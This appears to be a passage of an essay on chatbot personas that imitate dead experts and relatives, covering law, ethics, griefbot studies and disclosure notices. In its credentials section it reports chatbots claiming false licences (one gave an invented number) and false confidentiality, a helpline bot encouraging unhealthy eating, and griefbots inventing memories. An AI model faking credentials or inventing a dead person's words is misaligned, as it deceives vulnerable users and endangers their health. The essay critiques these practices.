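If she had died in New York in 2022, the rule on names would protect her until 2062, but the company could claim a broader exemption than in California. New York exempts works of "political, public interest, educational or newsworthy value", and a company selling health advice would certainly call it educational. The heirs would answer that the company uses her name to sell subscriptions. The statute leaves some room for that argument, because a work loses its exemption where the use of a name amounts to advertising.

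### Two bills that would not change the answer

In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a federal bill on digital replicas, as Donaldson (2026) reports for the law firm Holland & Knight. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 24 June, and the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026) showed no further action as of August.

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would cover every individual, "living or dead", famous or not. The right would last ten years after death. Heirs could renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if they showed they had recently authorised a public use of the person's voice or appearance. Families of people who died at least ten years before the act became law would have 90 days to register. The psychiatrist's heirs could probably qualify because her recorded lectures are still on sale.

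None of this would help them against the chatbot, because the bill also defines a replica as a voice or a visual likeness. If the company added a voice, the bill would cover it more clearly than California's law does, because the bill includes transmissions as well as recordings. A notice that the replica was unauthorised or made by AI would be no defence.

The bill excludes genuine commentary, criticism and scholarship, along with non-profit libraries and many non-commercial uses by schools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objects that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms (Trendacosta, 2026, *Tell Congress*). The worry is reasonable because a website can avoid liability by quickly removing whatever an heir complains about, and it has little reason to defend a student's parody of a dead economist.

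Denmark introduced its own bill on 8 October 2026. The political agreement behind it, published by the Danish Ministry of Culture, concerns realistic imitations of personal characteristics such as voice and appearance. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill would allow satire and social criticism, except for misinformation that seriously endangers others. The culture minister hopes it will take effect at the New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) explains that an earlier draft protected performers until 50 years after the year of their death.

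| Law | Status | Protection after death | Does it cover a text-only persona? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, names | In force | 70 years | Yes, if someone sells it under the name |
| California, digital replicas | In force | 70 years | No |
| New York, names | In force | 40 years, for deaths since 29 May 2021 | Yes, but educational works are exempt |
| New York, digital replicas | In force, amended December 2025 | Performers only | No |
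| NO FAKES Act | Bill in the Senate | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | No |
| Denmark | Bill introduced October 2026 | 50 years for performers in the 2025 draft | Probably not |

Legislators have mostly responded to imitations of singers and actors, who earn their living with their faces and voices. None of these replica laws protects against the imitation of an expert's judgement, which is what experts are paid for.

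### False words and old letters

Suppose the chatbot falsely tells a user that the psychiatrist privately doubted her own published research. Her family could not normally sue for defamation in the United States or England, because the common law treats reputation as a personal interest that ends at death. Relatives can sue only if the statement also damages their own reputations.

German law goes further. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court let stand a ban on *Mephisto*, Klaus Mann's novel about an actor who prospers under the Nazis. Mann had based the character on Gustaf Gründgens, whose adopted son brought the case after Gründgens died. The court held that human dignity deserves protection even after death, but that the need for protection fades as memory of the person fades. This principle is a sensible basis for treating Abulafia differently from Aristotle and is more flexible than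 a fixed number of years, but the ruling also suppressed a serious novel.

European data protection law mostly does not cover the dead. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) cites recital 27 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which excludes dead people's personal data but lets member states make their own rules. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, a period that would just have ended for the psychiatrist. France lets people leave instructions for handling their data after they die.

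However, her patients may still be alive. If the company loaded her case notes or letters into the chatbot's archive, the regulation would protect the people she wrote about. Medical confidentiality could also apply. A recently dead therapist's papers raise many more of these problems than Darwin's letters do.

Copyright gives her heirs another means of control. It generally lasts 70 years after an author's death, so a company that wants to display long passages from her books needs permission from whoever owns the rights. It covers her wording but not her ideas or style, so it would not stop a chatbot from recommending her methods in sentences she never wrote.

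### Can the dead be harmed?

The law can protect heirs without deciding whether the dead psychiatrist herself can be harmed. The oldest argument that she can't comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he reasoned that good and bad consist in sensation, which death ends, and that a person never exists at the same time as their own death. On this view, the chatbot can't harm the psychiatrist, though it may harm its users and upset her children.

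The argument assumes that harm requires experience and that it requires somebody to be harmed. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg attacked the first assumption by describing a person whom distant strangers come to despise because of a lie. The person never hears of it, yet most people would say that the victim was harmed. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in. People have a stake in their reputation and in the projects they devoted their lives to, and these can go badly without their knowing.

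In *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), George Pitcher distinguished the dead person as they are now, perhaps only dust, from the living person they used to be. He argued that nobody can harm the dust, but an event after death can make it true that the living person was unfortunate all along. In his example, if the world were destroyed during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would have been true while Reagan was in office that he was the second-to-last president, although nobody could have known it. The later event determines which description of the past is true without changing the past itself. Feinberg adopted this account.

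Suppose the psychiatrist spent her career warning against the careless use of sedatives, and the chatbot recommends them. On Pitcher's account, it was a misfortune for her, while she was alive, that her warnings would one day be reversed in her name, and the company is responsible for that misfortune.

An Epicurean can reply that this is only a dramatic way to describe a fact about the present. Her life contained the same work and satisfactions whether or not anyone built the chatbot. People may picture her as she was and feel sorry for her, but their sympathy doesn't prove that she lost anything. The duty to respect the dead could instead rest on the interests of the living, who want assurance that others will keep promises made to them and leave their reputations intact after they die.

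Pitcher and Feinberg have the stronger argument, because Feinberg's case of the distant lie is hard to answer. Anyone who accepts that an undiscovered lie can harm the living needs a reason why death should make such a difference. But their view condemns less than its supporters might hope, because it counts as harm only what sets back something the person cared about. A psychiatrist might have been delighted with a chatbot that repeated her ideas accurately if she wanted them to spread by any means, but she would have hated even a good one if she believed that treatment depends on a human relationship.

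The Epicurean view doesn't excuse the company either, since a patient who takes bad advice is alive and can plainly be harmed.

### Five conditions for a digital duplicate

In *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argue that creating and using a duplicate of a real person is permissible if it meets five conditions. The table applies these conditions to the Dennett experiment and to the paid psychiatrist.

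| Condition | DigiDan | The psychiatrist chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent to its creation and continued use | Dennett agreed and could veto publication | None |
| At least some positive value | It tested whether readers could recognise his views | Possibly useful general advice |
| Openness towards the people who deal with it | Participants knew that most answers came from a machine | Depends on what the company tells users |
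| Suitable steps to reduce harm | No outside access, and deletion after his death | Needs medical safeguards and a way to reach a person |
| No need for the real person's presence | A quiz did not need him in the room | Doubtful for personal treatment |

The conditions are fairly minimal, but the chatbot fails the first. Consent to continued use is especially difficult for the dead because they cannot watch what a duplicate does and withdraw permission when it goes wrong, as a living person can.

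The last condition matters more for a psychiatrist than for most experts. Patients who want only information don't need anyone to be present, but others want a particular clinician to know them and take responsibility for their care, which a duplicate can only imitate.

Spitale and Germani propose stricter conditions for what they call digital ghosts, mainly with bereaved families in mind. They want evidence that the person intended to have one, consent from the user, limited data and purposes, clear disclosure, and supervision by the family or estate. In one of their examples, a person may be happy for relatives to read their diary after death but object to a machine using it to write new statements in their name. The same applies to scholars, because publishing a book isn't consent to having a machine use it that way.

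### Is an imitation a form of commentary?

The strict conditions would rule out many practices that people have long valued. Plato wrote long speeches for Socrates after the Athenians had executed him, without permission from any heir. Historians imagine what their subjects would have said, and students learn by defending a position as its author would. If a person may write an essay on how Freud would explain social media, it seems arbitrary to forbid the same essay because a language model wrote it in the first person. Public thinkers published their ideas so that others could use and dispute them, and requiring the family's approval for every imitation would give families power over criticism.

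For years, Stephen Joyce refused scholars permission to quote the work of his grandfather, James Joyce. A similarly protective heir who held publicity rights could allow only flattering personas on the market. The Ford persona, with its "few isolated incidents", shows that models already tend to produce flattering portrayals without pressure from an heir.

The commentary argument works when the output is about the thinker. A student who asks a Freud persona to defend the Oedipus complex, or to explain what he wrote about cocaine, is studying Freud. The student can check the answers against Freud's books, and a teacher can mark the errors. But the psychiatrist chatbot's customers ask about their own insomnia. Its answers contain no claim about the psychiatrist that anyone could dispute, and her name is used only to make them more believable.

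Commentary has an identifiable author. Plato is known as the author of his dialogues, and readers have long argued over which ideas are his and which are Socrates's. When a chatbot's reply appears under the psychiatrist's name alone, the company hides its own role as commentator. If commentary were really the purpose, the company could easily put its own name on the interpretation.

The same distinction helps with other people's claims on a dead expert. Archives hold papers that donors gave for research, often before chatbots existed, and they have good reason to allow searches and quotation while refusing to supply material for a commercial persona. Students need freedom to question and parody the dead without writing to an estate. The public has an interest in an accurate record, which invented remarks distort. Heirs have the strongest claim in the first years after a death, when an imitation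 can hurt people in mourning. Spitale and Germani mention the parents of the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, who said that an avatar made by fans without their consent had "exposed scars". A great-grandchild who never met the expert can hardly say the same, but may still own the rights.

### What an heir can agree to

California law lets the owners of the right license the psychiatrist's name, and section 3344.1 doesn't require the product's advice to resemble hers. The NO FAKES Act would require a written licence with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, so heirs would at least have to find out what they were approving. But they own only a property right in a name. A daughter can inherit her mother's royalties but not her medical licence. The psychiatrist's husband could not have authorised a stranger to treat patients as her while she was alive, and he did not gain that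 power when she died.

The heirs' consent still has some value, because it removes their own grievance and they may know what the expert would have wanted. But it cannot turn an answer she never gave into her professional opinion, or make that answer safe to follow. It also doesn't release the company from other laws. Since January 2026, for example, California has forbidden AI products to falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

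A Harvard panel on 27 October 2026 discussed how far a relative can speak for the dead. O'Grady (2026), in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*, reports that the speakers included Stacey Wales, whose brother Christopher Pelkey died in a road rage shooting in Arizona in 2021. For the gunman's sentencing in 2025, Wales wrote a statement for an AI avatar of her brother to deliver to the judge.

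Wales told the panel that she had avoided anything she wasn't sure he would have said. The avatar did not forgive the gunman, because she didn't know whether her brother would have, and it did not ask for a particular sentence. She also tried to keep her own anger out of the script. This is about as careful as an heir can be, but she was writing one short speech for a brother she had known all her life. The psychiatrist's heirs would be approving thousands of replies in advance without reading any of them.

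Even with care, she could not fully control how people understood the speech. The avatar spoke of believing in forgiveness, which is easy to hear as forgiving the gunman, and Spitale and Germani describe it as addressing him "with forgiving words". The judge imposed ten and a half years, more than the prosecution had requested. In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals overturned the sentence, but not the conviction, and called it a "fundamental error" to have allowed the video and relied on it.

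Kathleen Coleman, a Harvard classicist on the panel, objected to the scripting itself. She argued that however sure a relative is of what the dead person would have said, writing it for them ignores the fact that "Nobody is ever completely predictable." Dennett's answer about robots supports her, because it surprised experts who had studied his work for years. His family would not necessarily have predicted his answer to a technical question any better.

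The third speaker, Leah Plunkett of Harvard Law School, called the law of digital resurrection "deeply unsettled terrain". She spoke mainly about what relatives may do with the recordings, images and accounts they inherit. Owning the psychiatrist's taped lectures, for example, does little to establish who may generate new ones.

The psychiatrist could have given better permission herself before she died. She might have approved an archive, forbidden personal advice and set a date for deletion, much as Dennett did. But she could not have vouched for answers she would never see, about drugs that did not exist in her lifetime, so even with her permission to use her name, the advice would not be hers.

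Heirs can reasonably approve a searchable archive of her work, or a persona that explains her theories to students and shows its sources. If the company wants to advise patients using her methods, it can hire a living psychiatrist to check the advice and put that person's name on it.

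## What users understand after being told it is a machine

Suppose the company behind the psychiatrist chatbot hires nobody to check the advice and only puts "You are talking to an AI" at the top of the screen. The notice is true, and a customer who reads it will know that no human is typing the replies. But they may still think that the replies report what the dead psychiatrist believed about insomnia, and that a qualified source, perhaps a doctor on the company's staff, vouches for the advice.

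A user can know that a speaker is a machine and still be wrong about whether it reports the expert's views or whether its answers are reliable. A museum actor who plays Darwin from his letters is human and reports Darwin's views, but may know little biology. A hospital's chatbot is a machine, but real doctors may have approved its answers. Readers who knew that AI wrote the comments in Grammarly's Expert Review could still assume that a comment under Carl Sagan's name reflected his approach.

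Hardly anyone thinks that Freud himself is replying, so telling users that they are talking to an AI corrects the mistake they are least likely to make. They are probably more often wrong about whose opinion they are reading and whether anyone competent has checked it. Therapist bots provide evidence about false claims to qualifications, and simulated relatives provide evidence about views falsely attributed to a real person.

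### Confiding in a program

People may still confide in a chatbot when they know it is a program. Joseph Weizenbaum's assistant knew the purpose and limits of his chatbot ELIZA but still began telling it personal things, according to *To chat or bot to chat*, a paper on the ethics of chatbots in mental health care.

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* uses the term "dual consciousness" for when people know that a chatbot cannot care about them but feel connected to it anyway. It quotes a user of Replika, a companion app, who knew "in the back of my head" that the character was an AI but still felt happy in its company.

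The same paper describes a three-week experiment in which researchers varied how much a chatbot revealed about itself. When it revealed things, people told it more about themselves and felt closer to it. A chatbot has no private life, so its revelations have to be invented, but a persona of a real person comes with a life story to draw on. If a Freud persona mentioned his low moods, a user might confide in it even after reading a minute earlier that it was a machine.

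Strong feelings about a machine don't prove that a user is confused, since people also cry over novels. But a user can read, understand and believe a notice that they are talking to a machine and still behave much as they would have without it.

### Real and invented credentials

Character.AI, a website where users create and talk to personas, had one called THERAPIST that claimed to be a licensed counsellor trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had been used in over 40.1 million conversations. A small disclaimer at the bottom of the page told users that the persona was AI, not a real person, and that they should treat everything it said as fiction.

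Taken literally, the disclaimer covers everything the persona says, including its claim to be licensed. But it is a weak correction, because it appears in small print while the persona makes the claim in the conversation itself. Cognitive behavioural therapy is a real treatment, so a user who tries one of the persona's exercises and feels better has some reason to think its training was real too. The number of conversations doesn't show how many users believed the claim, and some were surely just playing.

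For 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, a reporter pressed personas on Instagram for their credentials over several weeks, and most invented some. Users had built these personas with a tool from Meta, Instagram's owner. The reporter told one that they were severely depressed and asked whether it was licensed. It claimed a doctorate, board certification and more than ten years' experience, gave its licence number as LP94372 and offered to help the reporter verify it. It also promised complete confidentiality.

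The reporter knew all along that the therapist was a chatbot. A notice saying so would not have contradicted the licence number, because a real psychologist could have designed the bot or be supervising it. A user might also reasonably assume that a company as large as Meta would not let its software give a false licence number.

A chatbot that speaks as a dead clinician can cite real credentials. Carl Rogers had a doctorate and decades of experience with clients, so a user who looked up the persona's credentials would find that they were genuine and might attribute them to the program. That mistake is harder to catch than the false claim on Instagram, where a search for the license number a chatbot gave, LP94372, ought to have exposed the lie.

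A chatbot offered by a genuine institution can also give bad advice. Iftikhar and colleagues note that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its human helpline staff with a chatbot, then suspended the chatbot five days later because it had encouraged unhealthy eating. Callers who trusted the charity knew who was offering the service, but they were wrong to assume that the replies reflected the charity's expertise.

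Iftikhar and colleagues also studied language models that had been given good instructions. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors held 110 practice sessions with models they had prompted to follow cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), and three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The group identified 15 kinds of ethical violation. In several sessions, for example, a model classified quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3, all of which were old by 2026, and newer ones may do better. But clients can complain about a licensed therapist to a board with the power to discipline the therapist, and better replies from a model would not give them that recourse.

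Presenting a chatbot as an expert changes how people judge it. *From robots to chatbots*, a review of research on how people interact with machines, describes an experiment with chatbots that offered support. People rated an "expert" chatbot more harshly when it gave generic feedback, and rated a non-expert one favourably when its feedback responded to what they had said. Users evidently notice when an expert is vague, but this offers little protection against an expert persona that responds to what they say and gives bad advice, such as a Freud persona that recommends cocaine.

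The users who most need protection may be the least able to judge what a chatbot can do. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, another review, warns that people with mental illness may not understand that a chatbot cannot, for example, care for them in a crisis.

### Couples, therapists and ChatGPT

One experiment suggests that readers value advice less when they think a machine wrote it. For *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), Hatch, Goodman and colleagues wrote 18 short scenes from couples therapy and collected replies from ChatGPT and from 13 professionals, most of them psychologists. The professionals knew they were competing with a machine. For each scene, they voted for the best of one another's replies, and the researchers chose the best of ChatGPT's.

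In March 2024, 830 American adults read one reply to each scene, written by either a therapist or ChatGPT. Without being told which, they rated the reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it, and then guessed who had written it. They correctly identified 56.1 percent of the therapists' replies and 51.2 percent of ChatGPT's, barely better than chance.

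ChatGPT's replies scored 27.7 out of 35 on average, and the therapists' scored 26.1. Scores differed much more according to who readers believed had written the reply.

| Actual author | Readers thought a therapist wrote it | Readers thought ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 |

Readers gave the lowest scores to real therapists whom they had mistaken for a machine. Hatch and colleagues call this a stark attribution bias and suggest it may reflect a dislike of ChatGPT as a therapist.

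That reading may reverse cause and effect. Participants rated each reply before they guessed its author, so someone who found a reply cold could have concluded that a machine wrote it. The researchers also thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. To test the effect of a label, they would have had to tell randomly chosen readers that a reply came from ChatGPT and see whether the ratings fell.

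The study has other limits. Each reply was a single answer to an invented couple, and ChatGPT's were nearly twice as long. The prompt also described in detail the qualities readers would rate. In a later *Correction*, Hatch and colleagues disclosed that the lead author owns a therapy business, though it is unclear which result that would favour.

If labelling advice as machine-written lowers people's opinion of it, companies have a commercial reason to make the label small. They would also have a reason to add a famous name, since readers who know a machine wrote the reply can still credit the ideas to Carl Rogers. This is a guess, because Hatch and colleagues did not test named experts. It would be easy to test by showing readers the same labelled reply, half of them with Rogers's name and half with no name.

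### The grandmother and the scarf

Mourners who use griefbots generally know that they are talking to software. In Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), the researcher Anna Xygkou describes interviews with ten mourners. None was confused about what the bot was, and they said it had helped them in ways that friends, who wanted them to get over their grief, could not.

The article's writer also tried a griefbot of their father, who had died twelve years earlier, giving it a 100-word description of him and about a dozen of his emails and letters. Asked why he had always been so selfish, the bot described fighting for his share in a poor family and said how hard it is "to unlearn things that kept you alive". The writer thought this sounded like him and felt more sympathy for him afterwards. The remark may be wise, but the father may never have thought any such thing.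 The writer knew the bot was a machine and still came away with a new explanation of the father's behaviour.

In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) studied use over months. They interviewed 26 people in China who had each used a bot of this kind for at least a month. Most had simulated a parent or grandparent, and most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot.

One participant, a 29-year-old woman, had been talking to a simulation of her maternal grandmother for six months. When she showed it an old photograph, it replied that the day had been windy, and that the participant had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She had no memory of this. She told the researchers she could not tell whether she had forgotten it, and asked, "did the agent invent it?"

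Her question shows that she knew she was talking to an AI, so a banner saying so would have told her nothing new. She needed to know whether the bot got the scarf from something she had told it or made it up. The reply didn't indicate which, and only her grandmother could have told her.

Users also shaped the simulations. The same woman kept family disgraces out of hers. Another said she would gradually forget her father's sternness, because she didn't want him to be like that. When a bot simulating one man's uncle forgot things, the man attributed it to his uncle's old age. According to Li and Lan, talking to the bot first strengthens people's memories, then leads them to idealise the dead person, and finally mixes real memories with generated ones.

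The researchers did not measure anyone's memory before and after, so the progression rests on what people said in a single interview. The scarf is the only doubtful memory they describe in detail. They recruited on social media, where people who like griefbots are easier to find. But even one clear case shows that a person can understand the technology well and still be unable to tell its inventions from the truth.

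### Speaking about the dead instead of as them

A developer might try to prevent this by having the persona say "Freud thought" instead of "I think", which reminds users in every sentence that someone else is describing Freud.

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied 16 people who had lost a relative or friend. Each participant spent about 20 minutes chatting with a simulation that spoke as the dead person and about 20 with one that spoke about them, like a family archivist. GPT-4 wrote the replies from the participant's own description, and a researcher checked them and pasted them into the chat. The researchers explained beforehand that it was a simulation and introduced the colleague who would operate it.

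Many participants ignored the difference. When the archivist version introduced itself, several immediately addressed it as "grandma" or "grandpa". One asked his grandfather directly for advice about his path in life, and remarked that the third-person answer sounded like him. Another explained that he did not see the chatbot as a person but said "you" to it anyway. This behaviour doesn't prove that they had misunderstood, since people also talk to gravestones. It suggests that changing the pronoun has a limited effect on people who want a conversation.

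Participants judged the bots mainly by whether the replies felt right, and much less by whether the facts were correct. One man's simulated stepfather had the correct background but used a greeting that the real one never would have, and after that he "couldn't get back into it". A woman was put off by Spanish endearments that her grandmother had not used. However, the bots' only information was what participants had written in a short survey, so they had few facts to get wrong. Replies also took 60 to 90 seconds, and nobody used the bots for more than about an hour.

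Language models imitate tone better than anything else, so people who judge an imitation by its tone can miss errors in what it says. A Freud persona can sound like Freud and still misstate his opinions, as the imitations of politicians from *Question Time* sometimes did with theirs. A granddaughter talking to an imitation of her grandmother can at least compare its tone with the one she remembers, but most people who consult a Freud persona know his tone only from quotations and parodies.

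The third person is probably still worthwhile for public experts. Students asking what Freud thought have less need than mourners to feel that the dead person is present, and "Freud wrote in 1884 that" leads naturally to a source and a date. One of the 16 mourners preferred the archivist version because it "felt less like impersonating", but others found it awkward or a little inhuman.

### Mnemonic distortion

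What happened with the scarf may be an example of what the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward called "mnemonic distortion" in a November 2026 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*. She defines it as a harm to knowledge in which false portrayals of a dead person become part of how someone remembers them. Part of what the user then takes to be the person comes from the machine. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) sets out the argument.

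The harm depends on what Ward calls boundary conflation, where a bot's reply may mix the dead person's own writing, guesses based on it and pure invention, all in the same voice. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Much of it matches what you know, so you accept the unfamiliar parts too, and your picture of the author changes. If some of those parts were invented and not marked as such, you would now have false beliefs about the author.

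Ward accepts that human memory is already unreliable, and that a brother's version of a family quarrel can change one's own. A bot poses a particular risk because the user did not imagine the new material and can't easily check it. People also tend to overestimate how accurate language models are and to trust a source more if it answers them, and grief can impair their judgement. Some users say they want only the feeling of closeness. Ward replies that the bot still generates new claims, so a user who asks a simulated father about the news forms a belief about what the real father would have thought.

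Some experimental evidence suggests that machine-written text can alter memory. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a study by Sim, Eiger and Kohno in which people watched a short animated clip of a traffic accident and read a summary of it. When the summary got a detail wrong, people's memory of the clip shifted to match. The study used a neutral summary, not a dead person with a familiar voice, so it supports only the general mechanism.

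### Can the same thing happen to Freud?

Ward's argument concerns distorted memories of people the user knew, but it could also apply to authors the user has only read. The biography in Ward's own comparison is of an author, and people know authors through reading. Someone who has read *The Interpretation of Dreams* and then talks to a Freud persona for a month could easily forget which ideas came from the book.

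The woman who asked about the scarf had no way to check the answer, but readers can check what a Freud persona says. Freud's books, papers and many of his letters are in print, and thousands of people know them well. If the persona claims that Freud wrote about a windy day and a scarf, a scholar can look for the passage.

Checking is harder in practice, though. A reader can confirm a real quotation in a minute, but would have to search everything Freud left to show that he never said something. People also check only what they doubt. Experts on Daniel Dennett preferred an invented answer about robots to his real one because it fitted what they knew, and less expert readers would have had even less reason to check it. On questions that arose after the expert's death, the reader is in the same position as the granddaughter.

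A pupil who first learns about Chanakya from a persona has no earlier beliefs about him to distort, but can still end up with false ones.

Errors about public figures also spread further. A false memory of a scarf stays in one family, but a false opinion attributed to Freud can get into an essay, then a website, and then the text on which developers train the next model. The Museum of Public Relations may publish conversations with its persona of Edward Bernays as a book. Mnemonic distortion is therefore probably less serious for the individual user with a public expert than with a grandmother, because the expert matters less to them and the truth can be recovered, but it is more serious for everyone else.

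Ward says the risk depends on design, and some designs avoid most of it. Scientific American notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2018 imitation of his late father answered only with quotations from the father's papers. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes HereAfter AI, a service that plays back stories people recorded while alive, much as Dimensions in Testimony plays back Holocaust survivors' answers.

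The entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda's bot of her friend Roman Mazurenko at first replied with sentences from his real messages. Her team later enabled it to write new ones in his style. A user who had learned to trust the early version would then have needed a new warning, because the replies still came under his name but were no longer all his words.

### When reminders fail

Lawmakers have mostly responded to worries about chatbots by requiring notices, in some cases repeated ones. In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that repeated reminders may not work and could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius thinks it would be a mistake to expect reminders to do much to protect people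 who deliberately seek out a chatbot to talk to, since they already know it is a machine.

The two researchers describe ways reminders could backfire. A lonely person who is repeatedly told that their only confidant is not human may become more distressed. Others may confide more because a machine will not judge them. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports the researchers' concern that the law does not protect such disclosures the way it protects what people tell a doctor or lawyer. The Instagram persona's false promise of confidentiality would make this problem worse.

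Campos-Castillo and colleagues wrote an opinion paper and did not run an experiment. They want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording is best, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works. So the case against reminders is still largely theoretical, as is the case for repeating them every few hours.

The griefbot interviews give the argument some support. Participants in both studies knew they were talking to software, and many became deeply involved anyway. In the study by Li and Lan, the bot's mistakes were unplanned reminders that it was a machine. An answer that contradicted a real memory could end a person's immersion at once and make them reconsider what they were doing. A young man who had simulated a dead friend said he was afraid of investing his feelings and then being hurt again on discovering that it was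 "just an AI".

A history student talking to a Darwin persona is unlikely to suffer in this way. The main problem with an expert persona repeating "I am an AI" is that it distracts users with something they already know. A warning would be more useful at the point in the conversation where it matters. A Freud persona could say when it goes beyond Freud's writings, and when a user first mentions feeling hopeless, a Rogers persona could explain that no therapist is reading. That reminder would need to include a way to reach a person, because someone in despair who learns only that nobody is listening may feel worse.

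### What the law requires companies to disclose

Four laws now in force cover parts of the problem. Two require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and two restrict claims or services that depend on a professional licence.

| Law | In force since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
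| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Tell users of companion chatbots that they are not talking to a human, if they could reasonably be misled |
| California AB 489 | 1 January 2026 | Do not imply that a licensed health professional is giving an AI system's advice |
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | Do not offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it |

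Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, people must be told clearly, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system. The exception for obvious cases is a poor reason to leave out this notice when the system speaks as a dead expert. A company could argue that nobody expects a living Freud, but a user might suppose that a scholar was writing in his style. Article 50 also requires disclosure of deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic artificial images, sound or video. A synthetic voice like Bernays's could fall under this rule, but an ordinary text conversation would not.

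California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A Rogers persona that a divorced man talks to every night might well qualify, while a museum's persona that answers questions about the sculptor's life probably wouldn't. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, during long sessions, repeat the reminder and suggest a break at least every three hours. The law also requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which is likely to protect a distressed person better than any label. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

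AB 489 covers false qualifications in both a system's advertising and its output, so it would now be illegal for a bot to give a Californian an invented licence number. How the law treats a dead clinician is less clear. An app that displays "Carl Rogers, psychologist" accurately describes a man who plainly isn't providing the service, but the effect on a trusting user may be much the same as that of a false licence number.

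The Illinois law doesn't rely on disclosure, so a company cannot avoid it by adding a disclaimer. Even licensed therapists may not let an AI system conduct therapeutic conversations with their clients. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. Self-help material is exempt if it doesn't claim to be therapy, so a persona could probably explain Freud's theories but could not offer to treat a user's anxiety.

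None of the four requires a company to disclose whether a persona's answers match what the named person thought. A company could comply with all of them and still present invented opinions as Freud's. General consumer protection law may apply if the invented opinions mislead customers, but someone would have to bring a case and prove what customers believed.

### A sample notice

A company could correct all three beliefs in a few sentences. The notice below is an example for a Freud persona that has access to his writings. No regulator has approved it, and a company would need to test it on real users, ideally by asking them afterwards who wrote the replies, whose views the replies contained and who had checked them.

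> **Illustration only**
>
> A computer program writes these replies. No person is reading your messages. Sigmund Freud died in 1939. Where a reply quotes him, you can open the original passage and see its date. Everything else is the program's guess at what he might have said, and he may have disagreed with it. No doctor or therapist has checked these replies, and some of Freud's own medical advice was dangerous, so they shouldn't be used to decide about medicines or treatment. If you need help now, this button will connect you to a person.
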